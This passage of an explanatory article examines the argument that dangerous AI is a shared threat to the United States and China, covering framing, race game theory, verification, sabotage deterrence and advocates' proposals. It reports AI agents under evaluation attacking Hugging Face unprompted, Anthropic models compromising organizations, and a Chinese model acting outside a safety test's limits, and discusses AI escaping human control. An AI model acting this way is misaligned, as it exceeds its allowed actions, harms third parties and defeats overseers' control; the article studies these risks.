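# Framing dangerous AI as a shared threat to both the United States and China

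## What does it mean to call dangerous AI a shared threat?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and each treats the other as its main competitor. Some politicians, scientists and officials in both countries argue that the two nonetheless face a common danger. AI that people can no longer control, or that terrorists use as a weapon, would harm people in both countries, so both governments have reason to prevent it.

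Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, presented dangerous AI as a shared threat at a public discussion at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. He had invited Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two scholars from Beijing, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. "We need to cooperate. We need dialogue," Sanders said, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. In the transcript that accompanies Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue says that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

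Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had answered before the event began, writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." Both men were talking about AI safety, but they disagreed about where the danger lies, and therefore about whether the United States should work with China or try to beat it.

### Framing

Framing an issue means choosing which aspect of it to stress. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, a paper in the journal *Political Behavior*, describes framing as the process by which a speaker or a news outlet "constructs and defines a social or political issue for its audience." The paper distinguishes framing from traditional persuasion, which works by changing what people believe.

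A voter may believe both that Beijing would use advanced AI against American interests and that AI companies do not fully control what they build. When someone asks her about a deal with China, the first belief will weigh more if she has heard a speech about Chinese hacking, and the second will weigh more if the speech was about runaway AI. Her answer can change even though she has learned no new facts.

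A speech can't emphasize a listener's belief that AI is dangerous if the listener thinks runaway AI is fiction. That listener needs persuading first, so real messages tend to combine persuasion with emphasis. For example, the announcement of the April event from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, insisted that "this is not science fiction" before mentioning China.

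### Three messages about China

The shared-threat framing presents uncontrolled AI as a danger to both the United States and China that gives both countries reason to act. Someone using this framing might say, "If an AI system escapes the control of the people who run it, it could take down the power grid in Shanghai as easily as the one in Chicago, so both governments need to prevent that."

People with little else in common use versions of the shared-threat framing. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, contrasts it with talk of a race. He is a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a political committee that backs AI guardrails. The same month, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) that humanity shares the risks and no country can deal with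 them alone. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said Washington most wanted to talk with Beijing about "avoiding shared risks," according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026).

The race framing presents AI as a contest with China that the United States must win. An invented example would be "Whoever leads in AI will write the rules for everyone else, and that had better be us." The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* uses similar language: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (Axios, April 2026) called this the bipartisan approach and described Sanders as breaking from it. In this framing, caution is a disadvantage, because every month that American companies spend on safeguards gives Chinese companies time to catch up. At the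 Capitol, Xue called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed a worldwide race to build safe and reliable models instead.

Another message combines the two, calling for the US to compete with China for the lead in AI but cooperate on the worst risks. For example, a speaker might say, "We should stay ahead of China in AI, and still agree with Beijing on how to keep the most dangerous systems under control." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, argues roughly this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His plan for slowing the technology ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible." He wants Washington to keep advanced chips out of China, yet he writes in the same essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China," as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy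 depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also wants both an American lead and cooperation on safety.

The combined message may reassure Americans who would distrust cooperation on its own, but Beijing reacted badly to it. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook."

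It is safer to sort statements than people into these three groups. In April, Bessent scolded Sanders for inviting foreigners. In September, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, he said that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats." Both remarks fit the joined message, so he need not have changed his mind. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University sees getting leaders to use such language as a diplomatic goal in itself. She told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi needed only to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

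### Which danger?

"Dangerous AI" can refer to at least three things in these messages, and the case for calling each of them shared is different.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Zeng told the Capitol audience that it depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can still tell when and how to step in. A system that processes information very fast may leave people no time to spot the risk.

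Dangerous AI would be a shared threat because the harm could reach both countries. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet on that scale would be unlikely to leave Chinese computers untouched. In the most extreme case, human extinction, people in both countries would die, as analysts noted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), though they disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is.

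Small AI failures are less clearly a shared threat. By Amodei's own account, the July attack hurt no one and cost little, and an incident of that size gives Beijing little reason to fear for itself. The claim that loss of control threatens both countries is therefore stronger for more powerful systems, and people who doubt that such systems are coming have less reason to accept it.

**Misuse** is deliberate harm that people do with AI. The United States and China share the threat of misuse by third parties, such as terrorists who use a model to make a biological weapon or criminals who use one to break into a power company. A contagious pathogen crosses borders, and both countries run their essential services on software. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told the Associated Press that Chinese policy documents name finance, electricity, telecommunications and transportation as vulnerable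 to the most advanced AI.

Misuse by the rival government is not a shared threat in this sense, because each country worries about what the other could do to it with AI. That worry strengthens the race framing. A politician who warns of "AI-enabled cyberattacks" without naming the attacker can therefore lead an audience toward either the race framing or the shared-threat framing.

The remedies for misuse and loss of control also differ. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards developers build into a system and how they test them. Preventing loss of control depends on how carefully developers train the system, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Two governments could agree to keep chatbots from providing weapon recipes and still be far from agreeing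 on how fast to build more powerful models.

The remaining danger is **war that military AI starts or worsens**. A warning system might mistake an exercise for an attack, or automated weapons might respond to one another faster than commanders could follow. Either could turn an incident near Taiwan into a war that neither government chose. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so both would have a great deal to lose. Zeng argued that since AI is already hard to control, there is no reason to let it decide whether to use them; Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed human control over that decision in Lima in 2024. Each country's own forces endanger the other, even without a runaway AI or a terrorist, and both countries have an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

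### Kinds of talks, and the problem of checking

Diplomats classify talks between rivals by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track II talks include only private experts. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two diplomacy" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* gives the usual reason for holding Track 1.5 talks, which is that an organization outside government can offer neutral ground where senior officials and influential thinkers come to understand a problem together.

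The distinction between experts and officials is less clear with China, because many Chinese experts also advise their government. Xue and Zeng came to the Sanders event as academics, but both had served on a committee that drew up China's principles for governing AI, as Xue mentioned. Fox News described them as officials linked to the Ministry of Science. The same event can therefore be presented to Americans as "scientists talking to scientists" or as "a senator hosting Chinese officials."

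Any agreement that limits what the two sides build also raises the question of how each can verify that the other is complying. A satellite can photograph a data center as well as a missile silo, but the picture does not show what the computers inside are calculating. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators within AI companies, with access like that of an employee, much as bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this. Asking a Chinese laboratory to admit American evaluators, or the reverse, would be a far bigger request, and Amodei concedes in his essay that verifying compliance across borders is hard. A promise to warn the other side about accidents is a smaller commitment, since neither government has to open its laboratories.

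### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

In the AI industry, "superintelligence" means hypothetical AI that far surpasses human ability, and Sanders's panelists wanted nobody to race toward it. Since the end of September 2026, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence," or SI, as its name for all AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) traces the definition in Trump's order to an existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. That would seem to include an ordinary spam filter. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

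Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence and the White House wants America to win the race for Super Intelligence, but they mean different things by the term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve it for systems that meet or nearly meet the stricter definition. The White House said after the September summit that China had agreed to adopt Trump's label, but the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue" throughout.

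### Main dates, 2023–2026

- November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting in Woodside, California, agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: Officials of the two countries hold those talks in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use in Lima.
- January 2025: Donald Trump succeeds Biden.
- April 2026: Sanders hosts American, Canadian and Chinese experts at the Capitol.
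- May 2026: Trump and Xi bring AI into their talks in Beijing, by the account of Fudan University (2026).
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI accidents.
- December 2026: Trump, praising his new name for AI, adds that it "might be too super" at times and calls for some care, as Giella reports.

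### Why party matters

A president can issue a joint statement with China without the Senate's approval. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all 100 vote, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and the treaty would have failed without the 13 Republicans who voted for it.

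Presidents often avoid a Senate vote by making agreements on their own authority, and their successors can drop these just as easily. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump took it out, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Chinese negotiators may reasonably ask how long an American promise on AI would last. Congress can also block cooperation through the budget. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has kept NASA from spending money on joint work with China without special clearance.

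A shared-threat message that convinces only one U.S. political party can lead to statements and hotlines, but probably not a lasting treaty. By the spring of 2026, people in both parties were already alarmed about AI. Responsible Statecraft cited Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who considers AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It also cited the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, who had introduced bills to restrict AI's use in fields such as medicine and banking. But it said Bernie Sanders was the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation against the danger.

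## If both countries are in danger, does it follow that they should cooperate?

Not automatically. Two countries can face the same danger, know that they face it, and still each do better by racing. Someone who argues from a shared threat to cooperation needs at least four premises:

1. If AI escaped human control, it would harm both countries, including the one that built it.
2. Neither country can protect itself alone.
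3. Racing makes a loss of control more likely.
4. An agreement could lower the risk, and each country could check that the other was keeping it.

Even these four premises don't show that the countries should cooperate, because a country that holds back gives up some of the wealth and military power that AI might have brought it. The conclusion follows only if each government thinks the added safety is worth that loss, and people who accept all four premises can still disagree about whether it is.

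### Would the builder suffer too?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI "jeopardizes the security of all states." *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for the same premise using assumptions that supporters of racing already hold. People who want the United States to race usually believe that the first superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other great power. But an AI that could overcome China's armed forces could presumably overcome America's as well, so anyone who believes this has reason to fear losing control of it. A skeptic can answer that AI will be useful but never that powerful, though in that case there is much less reason to race.

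Other skeptics doubt that a catastrophe is likely. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that people could hardly conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This example shows that a catastrophe is possible but not that it is likely.

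Most writers rely on surveys to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. The researchers gave these opinions about something that has never happened, and they did so in 2023, well before companies were running today's AI agents. Even the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not show that such agents could beat people who were determined to stop them. So someone can put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand without ignoring any decisive evidence.

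### Can a country make itself safe by winning?

The case for the second premise is that Washington can regulate American laboratories but not Chinese ones, and a runaway Chinese system could reach the United States through the internet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a different solution in an influential 2024 essay. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety when the danger is greatest, and then set the safety rules for everyone else. For example, a developer a year ahead could stop for six months and still finish first.

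*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts part of this argument, though it opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. It acknowledges that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and that such systems may eventually do some of the research. A pact that slowed AI development would therefore slow safety research too.

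But the plan needs a lead that lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only the top level keeps out the best-resourced foreign intelligence services. If China can steal the leading model, a year's lead may shrink to weeks. They also point out that much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if the developer will stop when it is. A developer in a close race has the least freedom to do that.

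Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to do nothing while the United States builds something that could overpower it, and the United States to want to use its lead to work on safety. The safe-leader argument weakens as the lead becomes shorter or less secure.

Fear of the other country can still justify racing in theory. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it should build. But the 20% chance depends partly on what the United States does. If an agreement brought it below 10%, the government should hold back.

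### Does racing raise the risk?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of how a race erodes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works safely with probability 0.8 and otherwise causes a disaster.

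A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, each ends up choosing the safety level

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

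Suppose *μ* is 1. Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If their enmity falls by half, both choose full safety. With five bitter enemies, each chooses 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times in five.

In this race, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if the two enemies can see each other's skill, because the one in the lead has a reason to cut corners when its rival is close behind. This makes inspections harder to design, since inspectors checking whether the other side is cheating may also learn how close it is.

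The model assumes that caution slows developers down, so it cannot be used to prove that it does. Competition makes caution harder but does not always prevent it. AI executives who warned of catastrophe in September 2026 also cited Chinese competition as a reason to keep going, ABC News reported. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

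### When does holding back pay?

An example shows how the price of safety affects the choice. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to limit their AI development or race. If both limit it, each gets 6 points and there is no risk of catastrophe. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. A catastrophe would take 100 points from each country, so a 3% risk of one lowers each country's expected score by 3. The table shows the results for three levels of risk.

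| Chance of catastrophe | Both limit (each) | One races: the racer | One races: the limiter | Both race (each) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% if one races, 5% if both do | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 6% if one races, 8% if both do | 6 | 4 | −4 | −3 | Copy the rival |
| 10% if one races, 15% if both do | 6 | 0 | −8 | −10 | Limit, whatever the rival does |

**When the risk is low**, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China limits, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by limiting. If China races, the United States gets 0 by racing and −1 by limiting. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, when both could have had 6 by limiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries race even though both know they share a threat.

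**Medium risk.** If the rival limits, racing now brings 4, less than the 6 from limiting. If the rival races, racing is still slightly better than limiting, at −3 against −4. Each country therefore does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects his partner to go after a hare does better to hunt one too. In the example, limiting is the better choice for a country that thinks the chance of its rival limiting too is more than one in three.

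When the risk is high, each country does better by limiting AI development whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. If its rival limits, a country gets a payoff of 6 by limiting too and 0 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −8 by limiting and −10 by racing.

The switch from low to medium comes at 4%, because racing alone gains a country 4 points over mutual restraint and each percentage point of risk takes away one. The switch from medium to high depends on how much risk a country would add by joining a rival that is already racing. Joining gains it 3 points (5 instead of 2), so it should stay out only if its own racing would add more than 3 percentage points to the risk. A reckless rival does not by itself give a country reason to hold back, because much of the danger is already there.

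The shared-threat message therefore works by raising leaders' estimate of the risk, not by making winning less attractive. It can persuade a government that put the risk at 3% that it is really 6%, and that changes the game the two countries are playing. After that, evidence about what the other side is doing matters more than warnings. In the middle case, the outcome depends on trust, and on verification where there isn't enough trust.

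The level of risk at which a mutual pause becomes stable depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates this threshold for a similar game. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, both sides have to put the risk above 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times as bad, it falls to 1%.

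Roussel and colleagues found the same sequence in a more elaborate model, in which the winner of a race causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas then imply that both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 9 times, each does best by copying the other, and above that both pause. If one country is ahead, it may pause while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. Many Americans fear that a pause would lead to this, but the invented example leaves it out because it treats the countries as equals. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

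Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, reached a more guarded result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The researchers expect incentives to favor speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers. This condition is demanding because Washington has to believe in the danger, believe that Beijing does too, and believe that Beijing knows Washington does. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds accumulating dangers such as misuse to a race model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

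### Relative gains

The argument so far assumes that each country cares only about its own outcome. Governments also care about who is ahead, because a stronger rival can become a threat. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains, and it is the most serious objection.

In the example, a country that races alone finishes 8 points ahead of its rival at every level of risk, because a catastrophe would hurt both equally. A government that cared only about the gap would race no matter how likely a catastrophe was. One that also cared about its own score might still race. At medium risk, a country that races against a cautious rival gets 4 points instead of 6 but leads by 8. If it values each point of lead at more than a quarter of a point of its own, racing becomes the better choice again, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

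Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but "they have both professed the value of AI for global competition." Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

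One reply is that a lead is useless to a country if everyone in it dies. That is true of human extinction but not of a disaster that both countries survive, such as a ruinous cyberattack. A better reply is that losing the race may be less terrible than racers suppose. Roussel and colleagues found that the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be before a pause makes sense.

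Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the advantage would be decisive, because a rival only slightly behind could steal or sabotage the leading model. Their payoff table first gives a country 4 points for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. To reflect their doubts, they then lower the value of racing alone to 3, so a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Promises to share the benefits of AI would also reduce the incentive to race, if the country that was behind believed them.

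### Could each side catch the other cheating?

A country that signs a pact to limit AI and then secretly races gains an advantage over a rival that keeps to the pact. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail for this reason. Militaries want the abilities a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and without verification each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

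Katzke and Futerman answer that verification does not have to be perfect. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it expects the other to cooperate, so inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other will. The lower the risk, the more confident each side has to be. In the invented example, one chance in three was enough when the risks were 6% and 8%, but if they were 4.5% and 6.5%, each country would need to be two-thirds sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence helps, because a country that could cheat unseen would do so. Katzke and Futerman's answer therefore works only for leaders who already take the danger seriously, and whether Beijing's leaders do is a separate question.

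Large data centers are the easiest thing to check because they are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each do their own verification, using satellite images, intercepted signals and other remote sensing. Neither side could interfere with the other's monitoring, a rule taken from the treaty that once limited American and Soviet missile defenses. Governments' own intelligence has helped international inspectors before, as when they investigated Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

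Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often take their place. Governments could also use outside auditors, protect whistleblowers, and build monitoring into the chips. If Scher and Thiergart are right, the main obstacle is political, because each government would have to let the other's inspectors in.

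Governments have good reasons to refuse to cooperate. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty covering AI in general, since civilian and military uses look nearly the same and AI is becoming part of everything. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence projects, which would be large enough to stand out and could be kept in separate buildings from military systems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules, though they call the idea speculative.

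No current proposal deals well with improvements in algorithms. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same ability, and Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips and inspecting data centers could delay this, perhaps by years, but could not prevent it forever.

Crises can make governments more willing to accept intrusive checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11 as evidence that large threats can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. Some kinds of cooperation also need less checking. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits fail, because whichever country deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control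 it. Each side would also give up less, since it could stay in the race.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that uncontrolled AI endangers everyone, but they would rely on threats to prevent it. If one country came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They would therefore sabotage the project, and knowing this, no country would try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and they believe it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

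The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed worse than expected, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's enrichment program. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data center. Because none of this requires trust, it appeals to people who think a pact with China is naive.

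Deterrence through threats of sabotage requires both governments to believe in the danger beforehand, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. A government that saw nothing alarming in a new data center would not expect an attack on it, and might treat one as an act of war. They also expect AI companies to become much harder to hack. If that left missiles as the only threat, a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data center could lead to a nuclear exchange. Sabotage would at best delay superintelligence, because it would not stop progress in algorithms and chips. They do not rule deterrence out, because a race also carries nuclear risks and they can't tell which risks are greater.

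Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat for another reason. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The threat would be more credible if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then there might be little time to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want the two sides to agree on the steps of escalation, place data centers far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot. Their alternative to a treaty would still need some of the verification that a treaty would.

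## Who makes the argument, and what do they ask for?

Most people who publicly call AI a common danger want some kind of agreement, and few want to threaten Chinese data centers. Their proposals range from steps that would require almost nothing of the United States and China to a ban on the kind of AI both countries are accused of racing to build.

### How the speakers mention China

Campaigners for a ban tend to treat China as a necessary partner, or not to mention it. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Max Tegmark heads, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The text does not mention China, but the signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang,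 a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The signatories are an unusual group, but their agreement was limited. The statement does not specify who would impose the ban or what should happen if a country refused. By signing it, Bannon endorsed a prohibition but did not endorse a treaty with Beijing.

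The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, is more explicit. Its researchers' draft treaty, whose inspection rules were discussed earlier, would have the United States and China jointly lead the coalition that enforces it.

Company leaders differ on whether to name China. Sam Altman usually speaks of governments in general. In a statement before the September summit, OpenAI asked "governments worldwide" to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, ABC News reported. Dario Amodei names China as both a country to negotiate with and one that must not get ahead. Elon Musk has also backed slowing frontier AI development, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

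Some AI company employees spoke up first, signing a petition in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier," a phrase Amodei later borrowed. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The Security Council briefing

Altman and Amodei took the argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day Xi Jinping landed near Washington. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Both men asked governments to write shared rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone."

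Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's usual claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down.

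Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit the risks are catastrophic, and he called for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagreed about the main danger. He told the council that he worries less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They fought off the attack with an open model from China instead. Pakistan's foreign minister made a related complaint, saying that steps taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology." Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American limits on chip exports.

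### Six requests, from a promise to a ban

The advocates' requests are easier to compare when ranked by what they would cost Washington and Beijing.

One request is to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that nuclear decisions must always remain with people, according to SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025). Zeng Yi agrees, as did Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2024. The United States and China would each give up the option of letting a machine launch its missiles, an option neither says it wants.

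Altman and Amodei both want the two countries to **report AI incidents** to each other, and in November Amodei applauded the White House for agreeing with China on an incident channel. Both countries have incidents to report. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the German Marshall Fund lists three organizations that Anthropic's models compromised in July, and says that evaluators found Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acting outside the limits of a safety test. A government that reports an accident gives up some secrecy, because it reveals to its rival what its AI can do and perhaps which of its computers are easy to break into.

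One proposal is for American and Chinese developers to **share testing methods**. If they tested for the same dangerous abilities in the same way, each side could understand the other's warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to compare measurements, but comparing them with Chinese companies' would be more delicate. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains clues about how to make one. The results would also show each country how far ahead or behind it was, and in the race model described earlier, that knowledge made a disaster more likely.

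Amodei would begin with **a ban on AI-made biological weapons**, presumably because no government will defend such weapons in public. The United States and China have both belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since the 1980s, so formally they would give up nothing new. But that treaty has no inspectors, and a ban on using AI to break it would have the same weakness unless the two countries opened some laboratories to each other. This list therefore puts the ban after incident reports, though Amodei puts it before his alert system.

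The United States can do much of the practical work without China. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI asked Congress to require synthetic DNA sellers to screen orders, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. Such a law would protect Americans from a terrorist who ordered DNA from a US supplier, but not from one who used a foreign supplier that doesn't screen orders.

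**Agree on verified limits.** Amodei's plan for coordination with China is one such proposal. A June 2026 blog post from the Anthropic Institute, part of his company, also said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development." According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the institute wants systems that would let developers confirm that others had slowed, so that nobody could use a slowdown to jump ahead in secret.

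Each country would have to accept inspection and slower progress, but the burden on each depends on the kind of limit. A cap on how capable AI systems can be lets the country that is behind catch up until it reaches the cap, while a limit on how fast they improve keeps the gap roughly where it is. Amodei promises a slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." That may reassure American readers, but a Chinese negotiator would see it as a request to stay behind.

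MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Governments would also track AI chips and restrict research that could get around the limit. The United States would give up its lead and China its chance to take it, and companies in both countries would have to abandon their most ambitious projects. Neither Altman nor Amodei supports this. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

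### Limits for companies, or for countries?

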